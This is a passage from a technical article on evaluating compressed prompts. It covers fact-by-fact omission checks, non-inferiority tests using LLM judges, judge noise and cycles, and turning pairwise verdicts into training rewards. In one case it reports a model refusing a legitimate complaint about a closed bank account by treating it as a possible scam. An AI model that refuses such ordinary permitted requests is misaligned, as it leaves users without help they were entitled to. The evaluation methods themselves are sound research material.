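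Letting the judge reason before answering helped more than most of the other changes. It raised a plain judge's omission score from 0.57 to 0.67, but made almost no difference to the score when the researchers had carefully written the prompt to find omissions.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy that partly worked replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues' full version has four steps:

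1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. A second call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical.

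A single prompt can also carry out the procedure. An earlier GEPA search produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check each one, but it performed poorly with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the judge gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. A majority vote over three runs flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. This method caught more of the omissions than the four-step version, but it outputs only a score, while the four-step version names the missing fact.

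Judging each fact separately helps a judge detect omissions more than giving it a list of facts does. On one set of notes, a plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised the score to 0.634, while checking a similar list fact by fact scored 0.786.

The rule for turning verdicts into a final decision also affects how many omissions are caught. One missing fact among 38 lowers the share of facts present by less than 3 percentage points, which is easy to miss in an average. With the same verdicts and false alarms on 2.1% of clean notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

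Fox and colleagues also built their test by listing facts, which could favour a judge that works the same way. A simpler fact-checking method with different prompts did about as well at telling flawed notes from clean ones, which suggests that the advantage isn't specific to their prompts. A physician also sided with the four-step method on all ten notes where its verdict differed from that of the best of the eight designs. The physician didn't know which judge had given which verdict, but was an author of the paper, and ten notes is a small sample.

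The four-step method fails to notice that a statement was removed when the note repeats the same fact elsewhere. Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact from each of 57 notes that fully restated it elsewhere. The four-step method flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate. The restatement was nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor looking for an allergy in the usual place could miss it.

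This is often the right outcome for a shortened prompt, because removing repetition is one of the main ways to save tokens. It is a problem when the meaning of a phrase depends on where it appears. If "stove only" is cut from the instructions but remains in an example, the model answering the prompt may not treat it as a requirement.

### The check on a short prompt

Suppose a user writes:

*Plan a dinner for six people on Saturday for under $80. Two of the guests are vegetarian. My oven is broken, so everything has to be cooked on the stove. My brother might come too. Please include a shopping list.*

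A compressor cuts these 40 words to 15:

*Plan Saturday dinner for six, under $80, two vegetarians. Brother may come. Include shopping list.*

The short version reads well and looks complete. To check whether it is, a model first lists the facts in the original without seeing the short version, and grades each fact by how much losing it could harm the answer. The judge then looks for each fact in the short version.

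| Fact in the original | Importance | In the short prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| The dinner is for six people | Critical | Yes |
| It is on Saturday | Minor | Yes |
| It has to cost under $80 | Critical | Yes |
| Two guests are vegetarian | Critical | Yes |
| Everything has to be cooked on the stove | Critical | **No** |
| The oven is broken | Minor | No |
| The user's brother might come | Supporting | Yes |
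| The user wants a shopping list | Critical | Yes |

The short prompt fails the rule because it omits the stove requirement, which is critical. Adding the two words "stove only" fixes this. The new version still doesn't mention the broken oven, but it passes because that detail only explains the requirement.

A judge that compares answers could easily miss this problem. If the model given the short prompt happens to suggest a curry, its answer works on a stove, so the judge can't tell from it that any meaning was lost. If the model suggests a lasagne, which needs an oven, the judge will notice only if it can see the original prompt and checks the cooking method.

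Each fact in the list has to keep words such as "might", "only" and "not". If "the brother might be coming" is listed as "the brother is coming", the judge may accept a short prompt that presents his visit as certain. For the same reason, facts about actions should include who does what to whom.

The check also needs a counterpart for invented details, because adding a detail doesn't remove anything from the list. In Fox and colleagues' test, the four-step method's coverage score fell to 0.661 on added and altered facts, below all eight plain designs. A second check can list the statements in the short prompt and look for each in the original. That would catch the "four kids" that a small model invented in the divorce complaint described earlier. Neither this second check nor an entailment score that measures only whether the original implies the short version can replace the first check.

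The weakest step may be listing the facts, since a fact left off the list never gets checked. Chen and colleagues found that models were much better at judging whether a word fitted a rule than at listing all the words that did, even when they were given every candidate word. Reasoning nearly closed this gap for GPT-5.1. Listing the facts in a text may also be easier than listing the words that fit a rule, since Fox and colleagues' extraction method recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. For a short prompt, a person can read the list in under a minute.

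### Cost and false alarms

The fact-list check costs much more than an ordinary judge. The table gives Fox and colleagues' results and prices for one note per consultation.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt that looks for omissions | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
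| Four-step method | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

The single prompt's price appears to cover one run, but its detection rate comes from a majority vote of three runs. Single runs flagged 39% to 41% of the flawed notes and 6% to 10% of the clean ones. The four-step method costs less when several shortened versions come from the same original, because the list of facts can be reused. In Fox and colleagues' test, this lowered the cost to $0.14 per note.

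Whether the check saves money depends on how often the prompt will run. If shortening the prompt saves 1,000 tokens per run at $2 per million tokens, it saves $0.002 each time, so a $0.046 check recovers its cost after 23 runs and a $0.45 check after 225. Most prompts are shorter than a medical consultation and would cost less to check. But checking requires processing the whole original, so it rarely makes sense for a prompt that will run only once.

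*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) reduced the cost of a similar check for summaries of hospital records. A small model was trained on summaries that clinicians had written for past patients, to predict which sentences in a record belong in a summary. A judge then looked for only the 100 highest-ranked sentences, so checking each summary cost $0.03 to $0.13 and took under 20 seconds. The method needs thousands of past examples, which few teams have for shortened prompts.

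A fact-list check rejects a legitimate shortening when the list includes a fact the task doesn't need. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule from critical facts to facts of supporting importance, it caught 59% of the omissions but also flagged 36% of the clean notes. A simpler method, which checked about 62 facts without grading them, flagged nearly every clean note. In the dinner example, a rule that required every fact would reject the repaired prompt because the prompt doesn't mention the broken oven.

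Judges and experts often disagree about what is important. Two models that graded the same details without written criteria had a kappa of 0.18. With written criteria, agreement between two graders on a larger set reached 0.66. Even with written criteria, a physician who graded ten of the facts behind the four-step method's flags called only one critical at first, and six after reviewing them again with more context. Lin and colleagues' method ranked the omissions in each summary, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the top ten per summary.

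False alarms also rise on texts that nobody has repaired for a test. On notes from commercial AI scribes, the four-step method flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those without one, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Reviewers may have missed omissions in some of the notes they counted as clean. With a new threshold chosen on these notes, the single prompt flagged 32% and 5%. A team should therefore set the threshold on its own shortened prompts, including some that people have confirmed are complete.

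## Deciding whether to accept a compressed prompt

A fact list shows what a compressed prompt leaves out, but not whether the answers get worse. To find out, a team can have a judge compare the answers to the original and compressed prompts, usually on a sample of prompts, and then decide whether to use the compressor on the rest. If the prompt is a fixed set of instructions that runs with many user messages, the team samples user messages instead.

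The test has seven steps:

1. Fix the largest tolerable loss and the number of pairs before anyone sees a verdict.
2. Draw a random sample of real prompts, shorten them, and have the same model answer both versions with the same settings.
3. Have the model answer each original prompt a second time, and compare the two original answers to learn the noise level.
4. Show the judge the original prompt and both answers, in both orders.
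5. Calculate the net win rate and its lower bound, and compare the bound with the tolerated loss.
6. Read the worst losses and check important groups of prompts separately.
7. Send pairs with uncertain verdicts to people.

### Setting the tolerated loss

Compression is meant to save tokens, so the team only needs evidence that the compressed prompts don't produce much worse answers than the originals. This is called a non-inferiority test, and the tolerated loss is its margin. A 10-point margin on the net win rate would allow, for example, 28% wins, 38% losses and 34% ties. The right margin depends on how many tokens the compression saves and how much a worse answer harms the user. The team has to choose it in advance because almost any compressor passes if the margin is wide enough.

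An ordinary significance test can't replace the margin, because with few pairs it often detects no difference even when the short prompts do harm. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three people rated each of 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. The average ratings didn't differ significantly from 3. Since that alone doesn't prove equal quality, the researchers also showed that the averages were within 0.3 points of 3, a margin they had fixed beforehand.

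### Comparing the original with itself

A judge will often prefer one of two answers even when both came from the same prompt. Suppose it picks a winner in 66% of the pairs that compare an answer from the full prompt with one from the compressed prompt. If it also picks a winner in 66% of the pairs where both answers came from the full prompt, compression has added no visible variation. If it picks a winner in only 30% of those, compression has changed many answers, even if the gains and losses cancel out on average.

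The net win rate between two sets of original answers should be close to zero. If it clearly isn't, the set-up probably has a fault, such as always showing the first set in the same position. The comparison also shows how much the scores within a single pair normally differ. If two original answers almost never differ by 7 points out of 15, a 7-point gap between answers from the full and short prompts needs an explanation.

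Some of the noise comes from the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judges the same inputs ten times at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, but the changes in Gemini's verdicts between runs mostly cancelled out in its ranking of ten models. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. A team testing a compressor will therefore usually learn more from testing more prompts than from repeating verdicts on the same ones. Repeats matter more when the decision concerns a single prompt.

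Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves what the judge should assess, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that. Comparing originals doesn't show whether the judge notices real damage. A team can test this by deleting a vital instruction from, say, 30 prompts and keeping the pairs of old and new answers in which the new one breaks the instruction. If the judge calls most of these pairs ties, its verdicts can't support accepting a compressed prompt.

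### Calculating the bound

Each pair scores +1 if the short prompt wins in both orders, −1 if it loses in both, and 0 otherwise. Let w and l be the shares of wins and losses, d = w − l the net win rate and n the number of pairs. The one-sided 95% lower bound is:

d − 1.645 × √((w + l − d²) / n)

| | 200 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties for the short prompts | 64, 68, 68 | 128, 136, 136 |
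| Net win rate | −2 points | −2 points |
| Standard error | 5.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Lower bound | −11.4 points | −8.7 points |
| Is the 10-point margin met? | No | Yes |

The compressor is no worse in the first column than in the second. With 200 pairs, the team can't yet rule out a loss of more than 10 points. It also can't keep adding pairs until the test passes, because each repeat of the test gives a bad compressor another chance to pass by luck. If the true net win rate is −2 points, a test with 400 pairs passes about 63% of the time. Raising that pass rate to 80% takes about 640 pairs.

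A judge that misses differences makes the test easier to pass. Suppose it returns 14 wins, 18 losses and 168 ties on the 200 pairs. The net win rate is still −2 points, but the bound rises to −6.6 and the compressor passes. Recording a tie whenever the verdict changes with presentation order has a similar effect. The team should therefore test the judge on deliberately damaged prompts.

The bound also accounts only for sampling error, not for a judge's consistent preference for one side. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's uncorrected verdicts overstated Claude 4 Opus's win rate. The researchers tried several corrections based on human labels for 10% of the pairs. The better corrections gave intervals that contained the true rate about as often as intended, but these intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide. That is too wide to check a 10-point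 margin, so a team that needs the correction will have to label more pairs.

### A compressor that passed on average

Sen and colleagues tested SPSD (Sentiment Preserving Semantic Distillation), a system in which a small model is meant to shorten messages on the user's phone. The system shortened 146 of 248 prompts, with an average compression ratio of 0.45. It left the rest unchanged, including all the medical and programming prompts.

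The judge scored 121 pairs of answers. Answers to the full prompts averaged 13.84 points out of 15, and answers to the short ones averaged 13.50. Sen and colleagues had set a margin of one point in advance, and the short prompts passed the test (p = 0.010). The results are compatible with a true loss of up to about 0.8 points.

The win counts are less reassuring than the scores. With 34 wins, 35 losses and 52 ties, the lower bound on the net win rate is −12.1 points, so the compressed prompt would fail a test with a 10-point margin. Scores and win counts measure different things, so a team should choose its measure when it chooses its margin.

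A one-point margin can also hide complete failures. Suppose the scores for six of the 121 short prompts had fallen from 15 points to 3, the lowest possible score, and the other 115 had matched the originals. The average loss would be 0.6 points and the test would still pass, although one user in 20 would get a useless answer.

Nine pairs had gaps of 7 points or more. Five were complaints about matters such as identity theft or debt collection, and Sen and colleagues attribute those gaps to randomness and sensitivity to wording. Two were creative requests, such as a cat's journal, where compression changed the framing. Two pairs favoured the short prompt, by 8 and 11 points.

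The appendix includes one of the complaints, and it doesn't fit that explanation well. A victim of identity theft writes to "initiate a formal complaint" against Equifax and other credit agencies, and asks the reader to contact them and start an investigation. Given the full message, the model drafted a complaint, which scored 15 points. The compressed version dropped the words about a complaint but kept the request to contact the agencies. The model replied that it couldn't contact them and offered general information, which scored 3.

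The compressor had removed the request that the better answer fulfilled. That is evidence of lost meaning, but not proof, because the original prompt also asks the model to contact the agencies and might sometimes get the same refusal. Sen and colleagues didn't compare answers to the original prompt with each other, so we can't tell whether it does. Running both prompts ten times would probably settle it. Even if the answers differed only because the model is sensitive to wording, the compressor would still have caused the difference by changing the wording.

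The figures for the large gaps are also slightly inconsistent. If two of the nine gaps favoured the short prompt, the other seven went against it. Leaving out seven answers that each lost by at least 7 points would raise the short prompts' average by at least 0.34 points, but Sen and colleagues report a rise of 0.17. Some of the seven may have favoured the short prompt, or one of the figures may be wrong.

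The judge also saw only 121 of the 146 pairs, because an earlier screening step had removed pairs whose answers were too dissimilar. An average loss of 2 points on the missing 25 would have been enough to fail the test. The removed pairs may not all have been losses, though. In one, the model refused to help with a complaint about a closed Chase account, treating it as a possible scam, but answered the short version with five suggestions. A team should judge every pair, because compression is most likely to have made a difference, good or bad, where the answers are dissimilar.

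### Checking the worst cases and the groups

The net win rate counts every loss equally, whether the answer has a colder tone or includes nuts for someone with an allergy. Suppose the short prompt had left out an allergy in eight of the 136 losses in the 400-pair example. The compressor would still pass, and repairing those eight prompts to turn the losses into ties would only raise the net win rate from −2 to 0.

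The team therefore needs a second rule, such as no critical failures in the sample. People can read every large loss, and the team can run a fact-list check on the wins and ties, where a missing instruction may not have affected the answer. Even if they find no critical failures in 400 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the critical failure rate is about 0.75%, or 750 in every 100,000 prompts. If that is too many, the team can check each compressed prompt before using it or leave high-stakes prompts uncompressed, as Sen and colleagues did with medical ones.

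Some failures affect nearly every prompt of one kind. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested the compressor LLMLingua-2 on multiple-choice science questions, set to keep about half the tokens. The compressor deleted the letters that label the options, and the accuracy of all three models tested fell to 6% or 7%. LLMLingua-2 was built for long contexts, so using it on short questions was a misuse, but a team could easily make the same mistake. If such questions were 3% of the sample, the average would barely change.

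Overall results can also hide a compressor's failure in particular languages. *Lost in Compression* tested compressors in ten languages. When compressors trained on English data kept a third of the tokens, English texts retained about 60% of their usefulness to the answering model, Lithuanian texts 10% to 24%, and Chinese texts almost none. Another compressor, at its strongest setting, returned nothing for 92% of Chinese texts and gave no warning.

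Checks on small groups can detect a large loss but not a slight one. With 40 pairs and the same share of ties as in the example, the lower bound is about 21 points below the net win rate.

### When a shorter prompt gets a longer answer

A short prompt can cost more than the original if the model writes a longer answer, because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. Adeyemi and colleagues tested eight models on five sets of questions with short, checkable answers. At the lightest level of compression, a program deleted words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. The table shows the average change per question for the four models they accessed through paid services.

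| Model | Change in total cost | Extra output tokens | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | 0.1 | 15.3 |

Claude's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so about three extra output tokens cancel the saving from compressing the prompt. The answers also got worse in most cases. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 91% to 83% on school mathematics and from 63% to 44% on science and engineering questions.

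These prompts were short, averaging 33 to 117 tokens per set, and the program deleted words regardless of their meaning. Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, got a better result with longer, more repetitive instructions from a working system of AI agents. In a randomised trial with 358 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping about half of each prompt cut the total cost by 27.9%, but keeping only about a fifth raised it by 1.8%.

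Johnson and Lee also give the point at which longer answers cancel the saving:

largest tolerable growth in answer length = 1 + (1 − r) × (I / O) / ρ

Here r is the compression ratio, I and O are the numbers of tokens in the original prompt and its answer, and ρ is the price of an output token divided by that of an input token. If the original prompt is half as long as its answer, ρ is 5, and r is 0.5, then the result is 1.05, so answers can grow by only 5%.

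At those values, halving the prompt saves 4.5% of the total cost if the answers stay the same length. If those values are typical of the trial, most of the 27.9% saving came from shorter answers. The team then needs to know whether those answers were more concise or left something out.

Longer answers could also help a damaged prompt pass the acceptance test. This is an inference from separate findings; neither study tested it. If compression removes the detail that narrows a request, the model may cover several possibilities and write more. A judge with a length bias may then prefer that answer because the damage made it longer.

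One case in Sen and colleagues' appendix fits this pattern. A job seeker asks for help with car loan payments. The small model's short prompt left out the job search and added that the loan was overdue and that the person needed the car to get to work. The response to the full prompt asked three questions about the loan and scored 11 points. The response to the short prompt was more than twice as long, gave five suggestions, and scored 14. The judge may have been right to prefer concrete advice, but the advice addressed a situation the person hadn't described. The judge separately scored equivalence at only 2 out of 5.

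To check for this effect, the team can record the length of every answer and see whether the short prompts win mainly when their answers are longer. The original-against-original pairs are a baseline for how often the longer answer wins when both answers come from the same prompt.

A large win for compressed prompts needs the same check. In *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026), a judge preferred the answer to the compressed prompt in 34 of 40 pairs and the answer to the original in four. The researchers concluded that compression improves answers by removing conversational noise. Chance can't explain this result, but the judge's preference for a certain length or tone could. Collecting human verdicts on the same 40 pairs would take little effort and would test that explanation.

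### What other tests miss

A judge isn't the only way to compare answers, and some alternatives are cheaper or catch different errors.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | Which answer serves the request better | Lost details that didn't affect this answer, and errors the judge overlooks |
| Task accuracy | Whether the final answer is correct | Faulty reasoning or poor explanations behind a correct answer |
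| Embedding similarity | How close two answers are in overall meaning | Small but important changes, such as a different number or a missing "not" |
| Entailment | Whether each answer implies the other | Whether a missing statement matters to the user |

Task accuracy is the best test when a correct answer exists. In one mathematics problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. LLMLingua-2 cut the problem from 64 tokens to 30 and deleted the four eggs used for baking. A model that calculates correctly from the short version gets $26. A program can reject that result by comparing it with the known answer, while a judge has to redo the calculation from the original prompt. But most chatbot requests have no correct answer to compare against.

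Measured accuracy can also rise because responses become easier to score. When Adeyemi and colleagues told the small model Gemma-4-E4B to write in a clipped style, its score on science and engineering questions rose by 35 points. Much of the gain occurred because the scoring program could find a final answer in 88% of the clipped responses but only 49% of the normal ones.

Embedding similarity converts each answer into a list of numbers and measures the angle between them. It takes almost no compute but is poor at separating good short prompts from bad ones. In Sen and colleagues' appendix, the two answers to the identity-theft complaint had a similarity of 0.64, although one was a refusal. Two answers about a credit report had a lower similarity, 0.60, but the judge gave both 14 points, so any cutoff that rejects the first pair also rejects the second. For the divorce complaint in which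 the compressor invented four children, the answers had a similarity of 0.85, one of the highest.

Entailment is stricter, and often too strict. Adeyemi and colleagues also left the prompts uncompressed and told models to answer without words such as "the" and "of". For six of the models, 51.9% of all answers at this lightest level of output compression were correct but failed the entailment test against the same model's unconstrained answer. In one case, the unconstrained answer explained why a Harry Potter attraction is a roller coaster, and the compressed answer was just "Yes". The explanation doesn't follow from "Yes", so the pair fails, although a user who only wanted the answer has lost nothing. When the test checked only whether an answer implied the correct one, the share of correct answers that failed dropped to 11.4%.

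They argue that length doesn't explain the 51.9% failure rate, because cutting the unconstrained answers to the same length raised it to 80.4%. But a step-by-step answer cut off halfway loses its conclusion, so it would naturally fail more often. They also didn't measure how often two unconstrained answers fail the test, so the ordinary noise level is unknown.

The checker becomes less reliable as text gets more compressed. Adeyemi and colleagues tested it at each compression level on 70 pairs built to be equivalent. It wrongly rejected 2.9% of the pairs at the lightest level, 28.6% with only nouns, verbs and numbers left, and 50% with only nouns and numbers. A team could therefore use it on answers in full sentences, but not on telegraphic ones.

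Instructions about format need a separate test because an answer can be accurate and still break them. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) asked nine models to explain concepts such as photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, using prompts of about 2 to 135 words. Three LLM judges scored compliance with the word count and accuracy separately. Accuracy rose slightly with longer prompts, but compliance was worst with prompts of about 27 words. The judges agreed almost perfectly on compliance (a kappa of 0.90) but much less on accuracy (0.25).

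The size of the drop is uncertain, because Baxi gives an average compliance of 6.5 out of 10 at 27 words in one place and scores of 0.08 to 0.29 out of 1 in another. The models listed also differ between the text and the figures. A two-word prompt has no room for a 35-word limit, so good compliance at that length may only mean the answers happened to be short. Separating the two scores is still useful, because a program can count words or check a file format without error, which leaves the judge to assess only the content.

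### Sending uncertain pairs to people

People can't read every pair, so the team needs a way to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents a risk score for the majority verdict of a panel of judges. The score requires the probabilities the judges assign to each verdict, but no human labels.

A statistical model first learns how each judge usually responds. For a new pair, it predicts each judge's verdict from those of the other judges. Three things then raise the risk: a predicted preference close to 50–50, a judge whose own probability is uncertain or clashes with the prediction, and probabilities that change when someone swaps the answers or rewords the criteria. Ba and colleagues convert each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1 (u, c and s) and combine them:

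risk = 1 − ∛((1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − s))

With percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, for example, the risk is 0.79.

On Chatbot Arena votes, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human label in 34% of cases. The rate was 19.5% in the half with the lowest risk scores and therefore about 49% in the other half, where the panel did no better than chance. Sending the high-risk half to people discards almost no useful information, but about one in five verdicts in the low-risk half would still disagree with the human label. Some of these disagreements may come from unusual human votes rather than errors by the judges.

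A simpler method did nearly as well. Averaging the judges' probabilities and accepting the half furthest from 50–50 left 22.9% of the verdicts in dispute. A team without a statistician could start with this method and also send every pair whose verdict changes when the order is swapped.

Unanimous verdicts can still be wrong. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose answer A and the human chose B. The clearest warning sign was that the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Ba and colleagues' score also did better than chance at finding errors among verdicts on which at least 80% of the judges agreed. But no method based on the judges' behaviour can find every error they share, so the team should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

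A team should choose pairs for human review by how uncertain the verdict is, rather than by which response won. If people recheck only the losses and turn 20 of the 136 into ties, the net win rate in the 400-pair example rises by 5 points, even if the judge made just as many mistakes in the other direction. If the verdict changes with the order of the responses on 80 of the 400 pairs, people could decide those 80 and check a random 40 of the remaining 320. If they often disagreed with the judge on those 40, the whole result would be in doubt.

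The reviewers should see the original prompt and both answers without knowing which answer came from the short prompt. Since people miss omissions too, they should also get the list of facts the answer has to respect.

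## Turning verdicts into a choice or a reward

A pairwise judge returns only A, B or a tie. That is enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a shortened prompt, but choosing the best of several answers requires a ranking, and training requires a score for each answer. Methods for converting verdicts into rankings or scores differ in how many judge calls they need and how they handle verdicts that contradict each other.

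### From verdicts to numbers

Suppose a model has written eight answers to one prompt. The simplest method compares each answer with the same reference answer and scores it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average over many prompts is the system's win rate against the reference. These scores make a coarse reward. Once the model beats the reference 95% of the time, all eight answers win on about two thirds of prompts (0.95⁸ = 0.66). The eight rewards are then identical, so GRPO gets no training signal from those prompts unless the team switches to a stronger reference.

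The win rate within the group needs no reference. The judge compares each answer with the other seven, which gives up to eight different rewards. The average win rate is always one half, so it can't show whether the group as a whole has improved.

The Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the length correction described earlier, can give each answer i a strength θᵢ. Without the term for length, its formula is:

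P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, by maximising the sum of Wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j), where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. If A beats B in three of four verdicts, their strengths differ by ln 3, or 1.10. If B also beats C in three of four, the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even if the judge never compared the two.

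This makes the model useful when some pairs have more verdicts than others, or none. When every pair has the same number of verdicts, the model ranks the answers in the same order as their win rates. It also fails on small datasets with consistent verdicts, because an answer that never loses gets an infinite strength unless the program penalises extreme values. It is therefore better suited to ranking systems over many prompts than to rewarding eight answers to one prompt.

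Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without calculating a separate reward. For each pair, it minimises −ln P(preferred beats rejected), using the Bradley–Terry formula with θ = β × ln(π / π₀) for each answer. Here π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A narrow win counts as much as a clear one, and tied pairs are usually left out.

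| Method, for eight answers | Calls in one order | Calls in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, for comparison | 8 | – |
| Win rate against a reference | 8 | 16 |
| Win rate within the group | 28 | 56 |
| Bradley–Terry strengths from all pairs | 28 | 56 |
| DPO with four separate pairs | 4 | 8 |
| DPO with the best and worst answers | 10 | 20 |

Finding the best and worst of eight answers takes ten comparisons: four in the first round, three among the winners to find the best, and three among the losers to find the worst. This assumes that the verdicts don't contradict each other.

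Counting calls understates the compute needed for comparisons, because each comparison includes two answers. With a 100-token prompt and 500-token answers, scoring all eight answers separately takes 4,800 input tokens. Comparing all pairs takes 30,800 in one order and 61,600 in both. These totals exclude the judge's instructions and written reasoning.

### What each method does with a cycle

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three verdicts, so the result depends on the method used to combine them.

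| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Win rate with A as the reference | C first, then A, then B |
| Win rate with B as the reference | A first, then B, then C |
| Win rate with C as the reference | B first, then C, then A |
| Win rate within the group | All three get 0.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | All three get the same strength |
| Knockout | The answer that sits out the first match wins |
| DPO on all three pairs | Each answer is preferred once and rejected once |

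If the reference is a fourth answer, the judge never compares A, B and C with each other, so the cycle goes unnoticed. With DPO, the gradients from the three pairs cancel exactly in the first training step if the pairs are in the same batch. If the team collects only the first pair, DPO trains the model to prefer A to B.

Verdicts that contain a cycle can still be useful. If answers A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat a fourth answer, D, the win rates are 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D, so the model still learns to avoid D.

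Cycles can be counted from the number of wins alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula for verdicts without ties:

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 − the sum of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1) / 2

Here n is the number of answers and sᵢ is the number of wins for answer i. With A, B, C and D, this gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the largest possible number of cycles, so a judge without cycles scores 1. A judge that always picks the longer answer would also score 1 if all the lengths differ, so the coefficient can reveal inconsistency but doesn't rule out bias.

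### How often judges produce cycles

An LLM judge can contradict itself by picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two older judges did this when comparing three chatbots' answers to the same request. GPT-4-Turbo did it 4% to 8% of the time, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did it 21% to 23% of the time, close to the 25% expected if each verdict were a coin flip.

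When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all requests, no cycles remained among the 20 chatbots, but the ranking still depended on which chatbot served as the reference. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking slightly closer to the human one on Chatbot Arena, with 177 of 190 pairs of chatbots in the same order instead of 173. Adding a chatbot to a ranking of 20 this way takes 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduced this to about five by choosing opponents close to the new chatbot's estimated strength, with almost the same results.

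Cycles also appear in judgments of summaries. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but because eight summaries form 56 triples, a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle.

For one judge, Mistral Small 3.1, the cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were cycles. Eight summaries can produce at most 20 cycles, so a ranking of that document's summaries would mean almost nothing.

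Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle didn't improve agreement with the human ranking overall. Agreement rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for the other two. The rise and the fall each amounted to one pair of systems out of 28. Instead of repairing cycles, Gupta and Kumar suggest using them to find documents that need human review.

Allowing ties may remove most cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small judges on school texts and student essays, showing each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. It found no cycles. In most of the inconsistent triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. Triples of this kind made up 4% to 29% of all triples, depending on the judge and the texts. They can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable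 one. In a further 0% to 5% of triples, A beat B and B beat C, but A only tied with C.

Brocai and Becker also found that inconsistency on close pairs did little harm to a ranking. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after a swap on only 22% of the school-text pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings were almost equally accurate. Across judges, ranking accuracy was closely related to consistency on the pairs that humans had rated furthest apart, and barely related to consistency on the closest pairs. This is less reassuring for choosing among several answers from one model, because those answers are often close in quality.

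### Why a judge with good scores can choose badly

In Landesberg's study of choosing the best of four answers, GPT-5's scores captured only 21% of the possible improvement, despite an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg calls this share recovery and calculates it from average qualities over all prompts:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best answer − random choice)

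GPT-5's choice was the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, when a random choice would be right on about 25%.

A small made-up example shows how a judge can have a high correlation and still choose badly.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | First | 0.9 | 85 |
| Easy | Second | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard | First | 0.3 | 30 |
| Hard | Second | 0.2 | 35 |

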